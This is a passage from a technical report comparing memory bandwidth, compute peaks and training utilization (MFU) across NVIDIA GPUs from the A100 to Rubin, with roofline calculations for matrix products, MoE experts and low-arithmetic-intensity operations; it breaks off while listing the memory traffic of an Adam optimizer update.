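# Memory bandwidth per FLOP and realized training utilization, from the H100 to Rubin

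## How compute rate, memory bandwidth and utilization are measured

AI accelerators are processors designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Their makers rate them in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s and a PFLOP/s is 10^15. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) train many of the largest AI models, and their rating has risen with each generation, from the A100 and H100 to Blackwell and now Rubin. If a new chip has several times the rated FLOP/s of the last, how much more training does it do?

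The ratio of the two ratings is only a first estimate. No training run reaches the full peak rate, and the fraction it reaches can differ between chips. Memory may deliver data too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy; the claim that this increasingly happens is called the memory wall. GPUs may also sit idle while they wait for results from other GPUs. Sometimes the higher rating is for a lower-precision number format that the run uses only in part or not at all.

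### What an accelerator does in a training step

Training a language model repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. The backward pass computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the prediction error. The optimizer then uses the gradients to update the weights.

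Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of activations, the intermediate values for all the tokens in the batch. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK FLOP, because each of the M × N results needs K multiplications and about as many additions (NVIDIA, *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*). These products make up 99.8% of the FLOP in a layer of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, according to earlier work cited in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026). The optimizer adds very little, because it does a few operations per weight once per step, while the matrix products use the weights again for every token.

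An H100 has 132 processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors. In one clock cycle, each can do 4,096 FLOP on 16-bit numbers in its Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices, compared with 256 FLOP on 32-bit numbers in its general-purpose cores. Pedersen and colleagues calculate the peak 16-bit rate at the Tensor Cores' top clock speed of 1,830 MHz as 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, or 989 TFLOP/s, which matches the published rating.

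### Number formats, dense peaks and sparse peaks

That 989 TFLOP/s is the H100's rate for BF16, a number format that stores each value in 16 bits. The chip's rated speed doubles with FP8, which uses 8 bits. Blackwell added NVFP4, which uses 4 bits per value plus scale factors shared by small blocks of values, and is rated at twice the speed of FP8. MXFP8 is an 8-bit format that also uses shared scale factors. Real multiplications speed up somewhat less than the ratings imply. Pedersen and colleagues timed products of large square matrices on a GB200, one of the Blackwell chips. In their measurements, FP8 was about 1.8 times as fast as BF16 and NVFP4 about 3.4 times as fast, compared with rated speedups of 2 and 4. Part of the shortfall comes from handling the scale factors.

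NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, with an asterisk because both figures assume structured sparsity, a regular pattern of zeros in the weights that lets the Tensor Cores skip half of the multiplications. Most large training runs multiply full matrices, so their peak rate is the dense one, which is half the listed figure. Sparse and dense peaks are easy to confuse because 1,979 TFLOP/s is both the H100's sparse peak in BF16 and its dense peak in FP8.

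Chips rarely reach even their dense peak. According to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model by engineers then at Google DeepMind, the H100 and the Blackwell B200 usually reach only 80–85% of it. Power and heat are one reason. Pedersen and colleagues logged an average clock of 1,352 MHz while an H100 ran a long series of large BF16 multiplications. At that speed, the chip could reach at most 74% of its 989 TFLOP/s peak.

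### Memory bandwidth and the roofline

Data must travel from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM beside the processor, to the Tensor Cores before they can multiply it. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM and can move 3.35 TB per second to or from it. Whether that bandwidth is enough depends on an operation's arithmetic intensity, the amount of arithmetic it performs per byte moved.

The roofline model compares this ratio with the chip's own. If loading data and computing overlap perfectly, the slower of the two sets the pace:

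attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (dense peak) and (arithmetic intensity × HBM bandwidth)

The two terms are equal at the ridge point, which is the peak dense compute rate divided by memory bandwidth. For the H100 in BF16, this is 989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s, or about 295 FLOP per byte. Memory bandwidth limits operations that perform fewer FLOP per byte than this, and the Tensor Cores limit those that perform more. The inverse is bandwidth per FLOP, here 3.4 bytes per thousand FLOP, which is convenient for comparing the H100 with its successors.

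Neural network operations differ greatly in arithmetic intensity. The intensities below come from NVIDIA's guide to matrix multiplication and its *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, which both assume 16-bit values. The ceilings are calculated from the H100's memory bandwidth and dense BF16 peak.

| Operation | FLOP per byte | Ceiling on an H100 (TFLOP/s) | Share of dense peak |
|---|---|---|---|
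| ReLU (sets negative values to zero) | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| Linear layer, 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, batch of 1 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.3% |
| Layer normalization | under 10 | under 34 | under 3.4% |
| Matrix product, 8,192 × 128 × 8,192 | 124 | 416 | 42% |
| The same linear layer, batch of 512 | 315 | 989 | 100% |
| Matrix product, 8,192 × 8,192 × 8,192 | 2,730 | 989 | 100% |

The two linear layers differ only in batch size. The chip loads the whole weight matrix in both cases, but it uses each weight once with a single input and 512 times with 512 inputs. When the weight matrix is large compared with the batch, intensity in a 16-bit format roughly equals the number of tokens, so a layer on an H100 needs about 300 tokens per load of its weights to become compute-bound. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a batch of 2 million tokens on 128 GPUs, or 16,000 tokens per GPU. By this estimate,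 the large matrix multiplications in training should have bandwidth to spare, and any memory limit has to come from another part of the training step.

In FP8 the H100's ridge point doubles to about 590 FLOP per byte, but an 8-bit value also takes half as many bytes to load as a 16-bit one, so the intensity of the same multiplication doubles too. The threshold in tokens therefore barely changes, and How To Scale Your Model finds 243 tokens for 8-bit integers on a Google chip, against 240 in BF16. However, data that the software keeps in 16 or 32 bits still takes as many bytes to move as before, while the multiplications around it get faster.

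NVIDIA calls this kind of analysis a first-order approximation. It assumes that there is enough parallel work to fill the chip and that each input is read from memory only once, though real code often reads inputs several times. The analysis covers one operation on one GPU.

### Splitting a run over many GPUs

Large runs divide their work in up to four ways. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a share of the batch and then add up their gradients. Tensor parallelism splits individual weight matrices across GPUs, which must then exchange partial results inside every layer. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers to different GPUs, some of which sit idle while the first results pass through the pipeline and again while the last ones do. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks,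 called experts. Each GPU holds some of the experts, and each token is sent to the GPUs that hold the ones it uses.

The links that carry this traffic differ greatly in speed. NVLink, NVIDIA's fastest, joins GPUs into a group called an NVLink domain, which has 8 GPUs in a standard H100 server (an HGX or DGX) and 72 in the NVL72 racks that came with Blackwell. Beyond the domain, data moves over an ordinary data-centre network. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports A100 tests on a supercomputer where NVLink carries 300 GB per second in each direction and the network between servers carries 25. Engineers therefore try to keep tensor parallelism, and expert parallelism where they can, inside one domain. Data parallelism tolerates the slower links better. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (NVIDIA, 2022) reports that going from one copy of a 530-billion-parameter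 model on 280 A100s to eight copies on 2,240 lengthened the training step by only 3.5%, from 37.83 to 39.15 seconds.

### Model FLOP utilization

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) rolls the losses within a step into a single ratio. Google introduced it in its 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* defines it as observed throughput divided by the throughput of a system that harnesses 100% of its peak. In the terms used so far:

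MFU = (FLOP per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of GPUs × dense peak per GPU)

FLOP per token ≈ 6N + 12LdS

Here N is the number of active parameters, the weights used to process a single token. In an MoE model this can be a small fraction of the total. L is the number of layers, d their width and S the length of each training sequence in tokens.

The 6 is the number of FLOP each active weight requires per token in a training step. The forward pass takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes 4, because it needs two matrix products for every one in the forward pass, one for the gradients of the weights and one for those of the activations. KempnerForge's *MFU*, the documentation of a training codebase, gives this breakdown and attributes the whole approximation to the PaLM paper. The second term covers attention, the operation that relates each token to the others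 in its sequence, and it grows with sequence length.

The terms in the formula are not always counted the same way. Ding and colleagues subtract the embedding parameters, a lookup table for tokens, from N. The larger disagreement is about attention. A language model predicts each token only from those before it, so half of the token pairs need no computation, and some software therefore halves the attention term. *Performance metrics*, from the documentation of MaxText, Google's open-source training code, records a switch from the full count to the halved one. It puts attention at around 10% of total FLOP for sequences of 8,000 tokens, where halving the term lowers the reported MFU by about a twentieth. At 128,000 tokens, attention may be around 90% of the total, and halving it nearly halves the reported MFU of an unchanged run.

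*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* gives enough data to calculate utilization for one training setup. Its 175-billion-parameter model, which has the same design as OpenAI's GPT-3 (96 layers, width 12,288), ran on 64 A100s, each with a 16-bit dense peak of 312 TFLOP/s. One step took 13.75 seconds for 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 9,533 tokens per second. Each token requires 6 × 175 billion = 1.05 × 10^12 FLOP, plus 12 × 96 × 12,288 × 2,048 = 0.03 × 10^12 for attention. Multiplying the total of 1.08 × 10^12 FLOP per token by the token rate and dividing by 64 GPUs gives about 161 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 51.5% of the peak, compared with the 51.4% reported in the paper.

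### Recomputed work and lost time

The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass. If HBM cannot hold them all, the software discards some and recomputes them later. MFU excludes this repeated arithmetic, while hardware FLOP utilization includes it because the chip performed it. Including it makes hardware utilization a poor guide to training speed.

Hardware utilization can stay almost unchanged while training slows down, as the 175-billion-parameter model shows. With full recomputation, which repeats the entire forward pass, a training step took 18.13 seconds instead of 13.75. The extra pass raises the FLOP executed by a third, so hardware utilization for the slower version works out at about 52%, close to the 52.8% that the paper reports for the faster one. MFU falls from 51.4% to 39%. Google says it excludes recomputation from MFU so that MFU translates directly into training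 speed.

MFU calculated from step times leaves out whatever happens between steps, such as machine failures. A run that restarts from a saved copy of the model also has to redo the steps since that copy. Goodput is the share of wall-clock time spent on training steps that are part of the final run. A run with 40% MFU and 90% goodput uses 36% of its rated capacity to train the finished model. An MFU averaged over the whole calendar length of a run already includes those losses, so multiplying it by goodput would count them twice.

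### Which peak goes in the denominator

Suppose H100s train the same 175-billion-parameter model at 370 tokens per second per GPU, mostly in FP8. At 1.08 × 10^12 FLOP per token, each GPU delivers about 400 TFLOP/s. The same run's MFU is 40% when calculated against the BF16 dense peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 20% against the FP8 dense peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s.

Dividing by the BF16 peak makes an FP8 run easy to compare with older BF16 runs, although a fast enough run could then exceed 100%. Dividing by the FP8 peak shows how much of the faster arithmetic goes unused, but a run that keeps some of its operations in BF16 can't reach that peak. Ding and colleagues always divide by the BF16 peak. Pedersen and colleagues weight the peaks by format for a mixed run, and they saw the MFU of one such run rise at roughly constant throughput when the engineers switched it to BF16 alone.

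For this reason, the rest of this report gives each MFU with the peak used as its denominator and the delivered throughput, which is the model TFLOP/s that each GPU achieves. Delivered throughput depends on how FLOP per token are counted, but not on the choice of peak. When two chips train the same model with the same FLOP count per token, the ratio of their delivered throughputs is the gain in training speed per GPU.

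## Compute, memory bandwidth and memory capacity from the A100 to Rubin

Memory bandwidth per GPU rose about 5.7 times between the H100, which NVIDIA launched in 2022, and Rubin, which reached customers in October 2026. Peak compute rose 4.0 times in BF16 and 8.8 times in FP8. Measured in each chip's fastest training format, FP8 on the H100 and NVFP4 on Rubin, it rose 17.7 times. Compute therefore grew more slowly than bandwidth in BF16 but faster in the other two comparisons.

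The table shows the ratings used to calculate these ratios. The Rubin figures are NVIDIA's for the GPUs in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and the others come from its specifications for each earlier chip. All peak compute figures are for dense matrices.

| | A100 80GB | H100 | H200 | B200 (HGX) | GB200 | B300 (HGX) | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak, PFLOP/s | 0.312 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 4 |
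| FP8 peak, PFLOP/s | – | 1.979 | 1.979 | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| NVFP4 peak, PFLOP/s | – | – | – | 9 | 10 | 13.5 | 15 | 35 |
| Memory type | HBM2E | HBM3 | HBM3E | HBM3E | HBM3E | HBM3E | HBM3E | HBM4 |
| Bandwidth, TB/s | 2.04 | 3.35 | 4.8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Capacity, GB | 80 | 80 | 141 | 192 | 192 | 288 | 288 | 288 |
| Bytes per thousand FLOP, BF16 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
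| Bytes per thousand FLOP, FP8 | – | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Bytes per thousand FLOP, NVFP4 | – | – | – | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Ridge point, BF16, FLOP per byte | 153 | 295 | 206 | 281 | 313 | 281 | 313 | 208 |
| Ridge point, FP8 | – | 591 | 412 | 563 | 625 | 563 | 625 | 911 |
| Ridge point, NVFP4 | – | – | – | 1,125 | 1,250 | 1,688 | 1,875 | 1,823 |

The A100, H100 and H200 columns describe the modules in NVIDIA's servers; the plug-in cards with the same names have lower ratings. The Blackwell capacities are nominal, and software can use slightly less (186 GB per GPU in the GB200).

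Blackwell chips also come in two versions with different peaks. An HGX server holds eight B200s or B300s next to conventional CPUs. The GB200 and GB300 pair the same GPUs with NVIDIA's own Grace CPUs and allow them more power, which raises the BF16 and FP8 peaks by 11%. A GPU that delivers 1,000 TFLOP/s therefore has an MFU of 44% against the B200's BF16 peak but 40% against the GB200's.

### From the A100 to Blackwell

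The largest fall in bandwidth per FLOP within a single format came with the H100. Its BF16 peak is 3.2 times the A100's, but its bandwidth is only 1.6 times the A100's, so bandwidth per FLOP fell by almost half. A large BF16 linear layer needs about 300 tokens per load of its weights to become compute-bound on an H100, up from about 150 on an A100. Memory capacity stayed at 80 GB. Teams that also switched from BF16 to FP8 got 6.3 times the A100's BF16 peak, with 74% less bandwidth per FLOP.

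NVIDIA next improved only the memory. The H200 has the same compute ratings as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth and 76% more capacity. If both chips run the same training job with the same software and network, any difference in speed should come from the memory, so comparing them helps show how much memory limits the H100.

Blackwell kept bandwidth per FLOP within about 6% of the H100's in both BF16 and FP8. A B200 has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package, compared with one die and five stacks on the H100. Compute rose by a factor of 2.3 in the HGX version and 2.5 in the GB200, while bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.4. Bandwidth per FLOP was much lower only in runs that used the new NVFP4 format.

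The B300 and GB300 moved further in that direction. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) reports 50% more performance than the GB200 and an increase in memory capacity from 192 to 288 GB. The performance gain applies to dense NVFP4. Peak BF16 and FP8 performance and memory bandwidth did not change, so a run in those formats can keep more data in memory but can't access it any faster.

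### Rubin compared with the H100 and GB300

Rubin is the first of these chips for which the answer depends heavily on the number format. The next table compares Rubin with the H100.

| Format | Increase in dense peak | Change in bandwidth per FLOP | Change in capacity per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4.0 times | +42% | −11% |
| FP8 | 8.8 times | −35% | −59% |
| FP8 on the H100, NVFP4 on Rubin | 17.7 times | −68% | −80% |

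Rubin's ratio of bandwidth to compute is better in BF16 largely because NVIDIA raised the BF16 peak so little. FP8 is twice as fast as BF16 on the H100 and Blackwell, but 4.4 times as fast on Rubin. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, and the H100 has 132. Dividing each chip's peak by its count gives a Rubin multiprocessor 2.4 times the H100's throughput in BF16 and 5.2 times in FP8. A team training in BF16 on Rubin would have plenty of bandwidth for its arithmetic but would give up almost 90% of the NVFP4 peak, so there seems to be little reason to buy the chip for BF16 training.

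The 68% drop in the last row somewhat overstates the loss, because a 4-bit value is about half the size of an 8-bit one. Bandwidth per FLOP falls by about 35% when counted in values instead of bytes, the same drop as in FP8. This smaller figure applies only to data that the software stores in 4 bits.

From the GB300 to Rubin, bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.4 and the NVFP4 peak by a factor of 2.3, so a run that already used NVFP4 keeps about the same bandwidth per FLOP. The FP8 peak rose by a factor of 3.5, so bandwidth per FLOP in FP8 fell by 31%.

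### What the NVFP4 training and inference ratings mean

NVIDIA rates Rubin at 50 PFLOP/s for "NVFP4 inference" and 35 PFLOP/s for "NVFP4 training". Footnotes on the company's specification page label the inference figure as sparse and the training figure as dense.

According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the sparse mode uses a 2:4 pattern, which keeps two of every four values, and skips values close to zero in the attention and feed-forward layers. Operators switch it on with a flag in their inference software, and NVIDIA says most models need no changes. The relevant peak for training is the dense 35 PFLOP/s.

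Through the GB200, the dense rating was half the sparse rating. In NVFP4, this no longer holds for the GB300, which NVIDIA rates at 20 PFLOP/s sparse and 15 dense, or for Rubin. Halving Rubin's inference rating of 50 PFLOP/s would give 25, which is 29% below its training peak of 35. Using the inference rating unchanged would overstate that peak by 43%.

Even 35 PFLOP/s is a ceiling only for a run that does every matrix multiplication in NVFP4. Suppose 10% of the FLOP stay in BF16. At peak speed, a Rubin GPU needs as long for that tenth as for the other nine-tenths:

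time per PFLOP = 0.1 ÷ 4 + 0.9 ÷ 35 = 0.025 + 0.026 = 0.051 seconds

The combined ceiling is 19.7 PFLOP/s, or 56% of the NVFP4 peak. The same mix on a GB200 has a ceiling of 7.7 PFLOP/s, or 77% of that chip's NVFP4 peak. Rubin's advantage in this example shrinks from 3.5 times to about 2.6 times, before counting any time spent on memory access or communication. If the remaining tenth ran in FP8 instead, Rubin's ceiling would be 31.8 PFLOP/s. The slow growth of the BF16 peak may therefore matter more to mixed-precision training than it first appears from the ratings.

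NVIDIA is more optimistic, projecting that Rubin GPUs can train a 10-trillion-parameter MoE model on 100 trillion tokens in one month with a quarter as many GPUs as GB200s would require. Since Rubin's peak throughput is only 3.5 times the GB200's in both FP8 and NVFP4, a fourfold gain would require higher utilization on Rubin or a greater share of low-precision arithmetic. The MLPerf tests of November 2026 provide measured speeds.

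### HBM4 and the changes to Rubin's bandwidth

A GPU's memory bandwidth is the product of the number of memory stacks, the number of data connections per stack and the speed of each connection. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* why each is hard to increase. The stacks have to sit right beside the processor, and only two of its edges are available because the other two carry its links to the rest of the system. An HBM3E stack already needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so manufacturers mount both on a finely wired base called an interposer.

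HBM4 doubles the width of this connection. Each stack has 2,048 data connections, according to 3DTested's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher*, up from 1,024 in HBM3E. Rubin has eight stacks of 36 GB, and ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) gives the final speed as 9.375 Gbit/s per connection. These figures reproduce the rating:

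8 stacks × 2,048 connections × 9.375 Gbit/s ÷ 8 bits per byte = 19.2 TB/s

Blackwell also has eight stacks, and its 8 TB/s works out to 7.8 Gbit/s per connection. Most of Rubin's gain over Blackwell comes from the wider interface, which doubled bandwidth, while faster signalling added another 20%. Relative to the H100, Rubin gains a factor of 1.6 from more stacks, 2 from the wider interface and 1.8 from faster signalling.

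The memory bandwidth figure for Rubin changed several times before the chip shipped. NVIDIA announced 13 TB/s in March 2025, according to TweakTown. With eight HBM4 stacks, this would have required only 6.3 Gbit/s per connection. Later that year the figure was 20.5 TB/s, at 10 Gbit/s per connection, according to *Another Giant Leap* by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In January 2026 it reached about 22 TB/s. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026) covered this last change, but the total rise since March 2025 was closer to 70%.

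Competition seems to have driven the increases. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA wanted to catch up with the bandwidth of AMD's next accelerator, which TweakTown puts at 19.6 TB/s, and asked memory makers for speeds well above the HBM4 standard. Market research cited by 3DTested says NVIDIA asked for more than 11 Gbit/s per connection, which forced all three suppliers to rework their designs. SemiAnalysis doubted that the suppliers would reach the requested speeds and expected the first chips to ship with close to 20 TB/s.

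That forecast held up well. In October 2026 NVIDIA lowered the rating from 22 to 19.2 TB/s. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) describes the change as a quiet edit to the specification sheet. According to *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (TecStudio, 2026), NVIDIA said the earlier figures were preliminary targets and the new ones reflect what the system sustains in volume production. NVIDIA added that independent benchmarks published by then had used hardware with the production specifications.

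The peak compute ratings of the GPU in the NVL72 rack stayed the same, so bandwidth per FLOP fell by 13% in every format. At 22 TB/s, Rubin would have offered 5.5 bytes per thousand FLOP in BF16, 1.3 in FP8 and 0.63 in NVFP4. Ratios from before October 2026 are too high. With those ratios, the same formats gain and lose bandwidth per FLOP, but the fall in FP8 since the H100 is 26% instead of 35%.

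NVIDIA also cut NVLink speed from 3.6 to 3 TB/s per GPU, counting both directions, and raised the speed of the network beyond the rack from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s. For MoE models that spread their experts over a whole rack, the NVLink cut could matter as much as the cut to memory, because tokens travel over NVLink in every MoE layer.

The eight-GPU version, the HGX Rubin NVL8, had larger cuts. TecStudio reports that its total memory bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s, or about 16 TB/s per GPU. The article also reports that FP8 throughput fell from 140 to 130 PFLOP/s and NVFP4 training throughput from 280 to 270 PFLOP/s, figures consistent with totals for eight GPUs. The new bandwidth and FP8 totals, which are rounded, give about 1.0 byte per thousand FLOP, compared with 1.1 in the rack. According to ServerNews, the server's memory capacity fell from 2.3 to 2 TB.

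### Memory capacity

Memory capacity grew more slowly than bandwidth. Rubin has 3.6 times the capacity of the H100, but every compute peak grew by a larger factor. Its capacity is no greater than the GB300's. For each PFLOP/s of dense FP8 peak, the H100 has 40 GB, the GB300 has 58 GB and Rubin has 16 GB. Rubin has only 8 GB per PFLOP/s at its NVFP4 peak.

Lower memory capacity per FLOP is not a problem by itself. The memory a training run needs depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text in each batch, and replacing H100s with Rubins one for one provides 3.6 times as much memory. The lower ratio becomes a problem when a team uses fewer chips because each is faster. A thousand H100s have a combined FP8 peak of 1,979 PFLOP/s and 80 TB of HBM. Matching that peak takes 113 Rubins in FP8, with 33 TB, or 57 in NVFP4, with 16 TB. The same model and batch then have to fit in about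 two-fifths of the memory with FP8, or one-fifth with NVFP4.

Whether this becomes a constraint also depends on how developers use the memory they have. Patel and colleagues argue that models grow to fill whatever HBM becomes available. When a chip with more memory arrives, they say, engineers relax memory-saving measures such as recomputing activations, then have to bring them back once the models have grown. The argument is plausible, but it concerns the choices of model designers as much as the hardware, and it would hold even if capacity kept pace with compute exactly.

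The memory that GPUs share over NVLink has grown more from the increase in the number of GPUs connected than from the increase in each GPU's capacity. Eight H100s in a server share 0.64 TB of HBM, while the 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack share 20.7 TB, about 32 times as much. A large MoE model that had to spread its weights over many H100 servers, and send data between them over the slower network, may fit into one or a few Vera Rubin racks.

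### The long-run trend in "AI and Memory Wall"

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami et al., 2024), the best-known statement of the memory-wall argument for AI, found that the peak FLOP/s of server hardware grew 3.0 times every two years over 20 years, while the bandwidth of DRAM grew 1.6 times and that of the links between chips 1.4 times. Over the full 20 years, compute grew roughly 60,000 times and memory bandwidth about 100 times. The paper concluded that memory had become the main bottleneck in AI applications, particularly in serving models to users.

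The step from the A100 to the H100 fits this trend almost exactly, with 3.2 times the BF16 compute and 1.6 times the bandwidth in about two years. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, the same trend would increase compute ninefold and bandwidth 2.6-fold, reducing bandwidth per FLOP by 72% and creating a severe bandwidth shortage.

FP8 compute rose almost ninefold, while bandwidth rose 5.7 times, more than twice what the long-run DRAM trend implies. HBM improved faster than that trend because NVIDIA could add stacks as well as use better ones, and because HBM4 doubled the width of the interface. Neither is easy to repeat every generation, because the processor's edges have limited room and the wiring under it is already dense.

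At each chip's fastest format, bytes per FLOP fell by 68%, which is close to the trend. But about half of the increase in compute comes from the switch from 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, which also reduces the bytes per value. Long-run series of peak FLOP/s contain similar switches, since the headline figures for AI hardware moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic during those 20 years. A trend in bytes per FLOP that spans several formats makes memory look scarcer than it is for a program that stores its data in the smaller format.

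Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, make the memory-wall case mainly for inference rather than training. When a model generates text, it produces one token at a time for each user, and the chip reloads the weights for every new token. This keeps arithmetic intensity far below the ridge point on almost any current accelerator. Reading a prompt, they note, is usually compute-bound because the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel.

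Training is like reading a prompt in this respect. In FP8, each weight takes one byte to load and two FLOP per token to use, so reaching Rubin's ridge point of 911 FLOP per byte takes about 460 tokens per load, compared with about 300 on the H100. A GPU in a large run may process 16,000 tokens in a step. The decline in bandwidth per FLOP has therefore narrowed the margin for the large matrix products in training, but the margin is still wide.

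## Which parts of a training step memory limits

Matrix products account for nearly all the arithmetic in a training step but a smaller share of its time. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its training library, gives their share of execution time as about 70% for Llama 3 405B and less than 50% for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3 405B is a dense model, so every token uses all of its 405 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 is an MoE model that uses 37 billion of its 685 billion parameters for each token.

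NVIDIA attributes the rest to operations whose duration depends on how many tensors the software handles rather than how many FLOP they require. Memory bandwidth limits only some of these operations. Placing each part of the step on the roofline distinguishes the parts limited by memory bandwidth from those limited by something else.

### Matrix products

In a 16-bit format, the product of an M × K matrix and a K × N matrix moves at least 2 × (MK + KN + MN) bytes. Its arithmetic intensity is therefore

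2MNK ÷ 2(MK + KN + MN) = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/K + 1/N)

which is always lower than the smallest of the three dimensions. A product needs to be large in every direction to reach a high intensity.

Llama 3 405B has a hidden size of 16,384 and an inner feed-forward size of 53,248. Tensor parallelism over 8 GPUs leaves each one with a 16,384 × 6,656 slice of the weight matrix. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens:

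FLOP = 2 × 8,192 × 16,384 × 6,656 = 1.79 × 10^12

bytes = 2 × (134 million + 109 million + 55 million) = 596 million

The matrix product performs 3,000 FLOP per byte, about ten times the H100's BF16 ridge point of 295. At peak rates, an H100 needs 1.81 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.18 milliseconds to move the data. The product would remain compute-limited even if the code read its inputs from HBM several times.

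The experts in an MoE model are much smaller. A DeepSeek-V3 expert has weight matrices of 7,168 × 2,048, and each token goes to 8 of 256 experts. If each GPU held all 256 experts and processed 4,096 tokens at a time, each expert would receive 4,096 × 8 ÷ 256 = 128 tokens on average, about the number NVIDIA gives for this model. The intensity would be 119 FLOP per byte, and bandwidth would limit an H100 to 40% of its BF16 peak.

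Expert parallelism raises the intensity by pooling tokens from several GPUs. With the experts spread over 8 GPUs, each expert receives 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens. With 64 GPUs it receives 8,192:

1 ÷ (1/1,024 + 1/7,168 + 1/2,048) = 623 FLOP per byte

1 ÷ (1/8,192 + 1/7,168 + 1/2,048) = 1,333 FLOP per byte

Each GPU does the same amount of arithmetic in both cases, but it loads the weights of 32 experts in the first and 4 in the second. Further pooling would help little, because an expert only 2,048 wide can't exceed about 1,600 FLOP per byte however many tokens it receives. Pooling also requires more communication. A group of 64 GPUs spans eight H100 servers but fits inside one NVL72 rack. The DeepSeek-V3 training benchmarks measure this difference.

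Halving the bits of every value doubles a product's intensity. On the H100 and Blackwell, it also doubles the peak, so a compute-limited product should stay compute-limited. But software usually writes the result of a low-precision product in 16 bits, so only the two inputs shrink. On Rubin, the FP8 peak also rises by more than the intensity. The next table shows intensity divided by the ridge point, assuming 16-bit results and 4.5 bits per NVFP4 value, which includes the block scale factors. Memory bandwidth limits any product with a ratio below 1.

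| Matrix product | H100, BF16 | H100, FP8 | Rubin, FP8 | Rubin, NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B feed-forward slice, 8,192 tokens | 10.2 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 expert, 8,192 tokens | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 expert, 1,024 tokens | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 expert, 128 tokens | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The dense product's intensity is well above the ridge point in every case. The expert with 1,024 tokens has about twice the intensity it needs on an H100, but it is only at the ridge point on Rubin in NVFP4. Real code moves more data than the minimum, so bandwidth would probably limit this expert on Rubin. A layout that suits H100s may therefore be too narrow for Rubin, even if the model stays the same.

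### Operations below the ridge point

Most of the other operations in a layer do very little arithmetic per value. A residual addition, which adds a layer's input to its output, reads two 16-bit values and writes one for each FLOP. That is 6 bytes per FLOP, or 0.17 FLOP per byte, so memory bandwidth limits it to 0.56 TFLOP/s on an H100. Normalization, which rescales each token's values to a standard range, and the activation functions inside the feed-forward layers do somewhat more arithmetic but are still far below the ridge point on every chip.

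Low-precision training adds format conversion, another operation of this type. The software reads each 16-bit value, chooses a scale factor and writes an 8-bit or 4-bit version. NVIDIA explains that MXFP8 needs two versions because the forward and backward passes group the values into blocks along different directions. With two 8-bit versions, the conversion writes as many bytes as it reads.

These operations get faster with bandwidth, while the matrix products get faster with peak compute. When the residual addition for the same 8,192 tokens of Llama 3 405B is divided evenly among the 8 GPUs, each GPU moves 101 MB. This takes 30 microseconds on an H100, or 1.7% as long as the BF16 matrix product above. On Rubin, the addition takes 5.2 microseconds and the matrix product in NVFP4 takes 51, so the ratio rises to 10%. One addition still takes little time, but a layer contains many operations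 like it, and each now takes six times as long relative to the matrix product.

The optimizer update also has a very low intensity. Adam, the standard optimizer, keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight and two running averages called moments, one of the gradient and one of its square. For each parameter, an update with 32-bit moments moves:

- 16 bytes to read the gradient, the master weight and both moments
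- 12 bytes to write back the master weight and both moments
- 2 bytes to write the new BF16 weight

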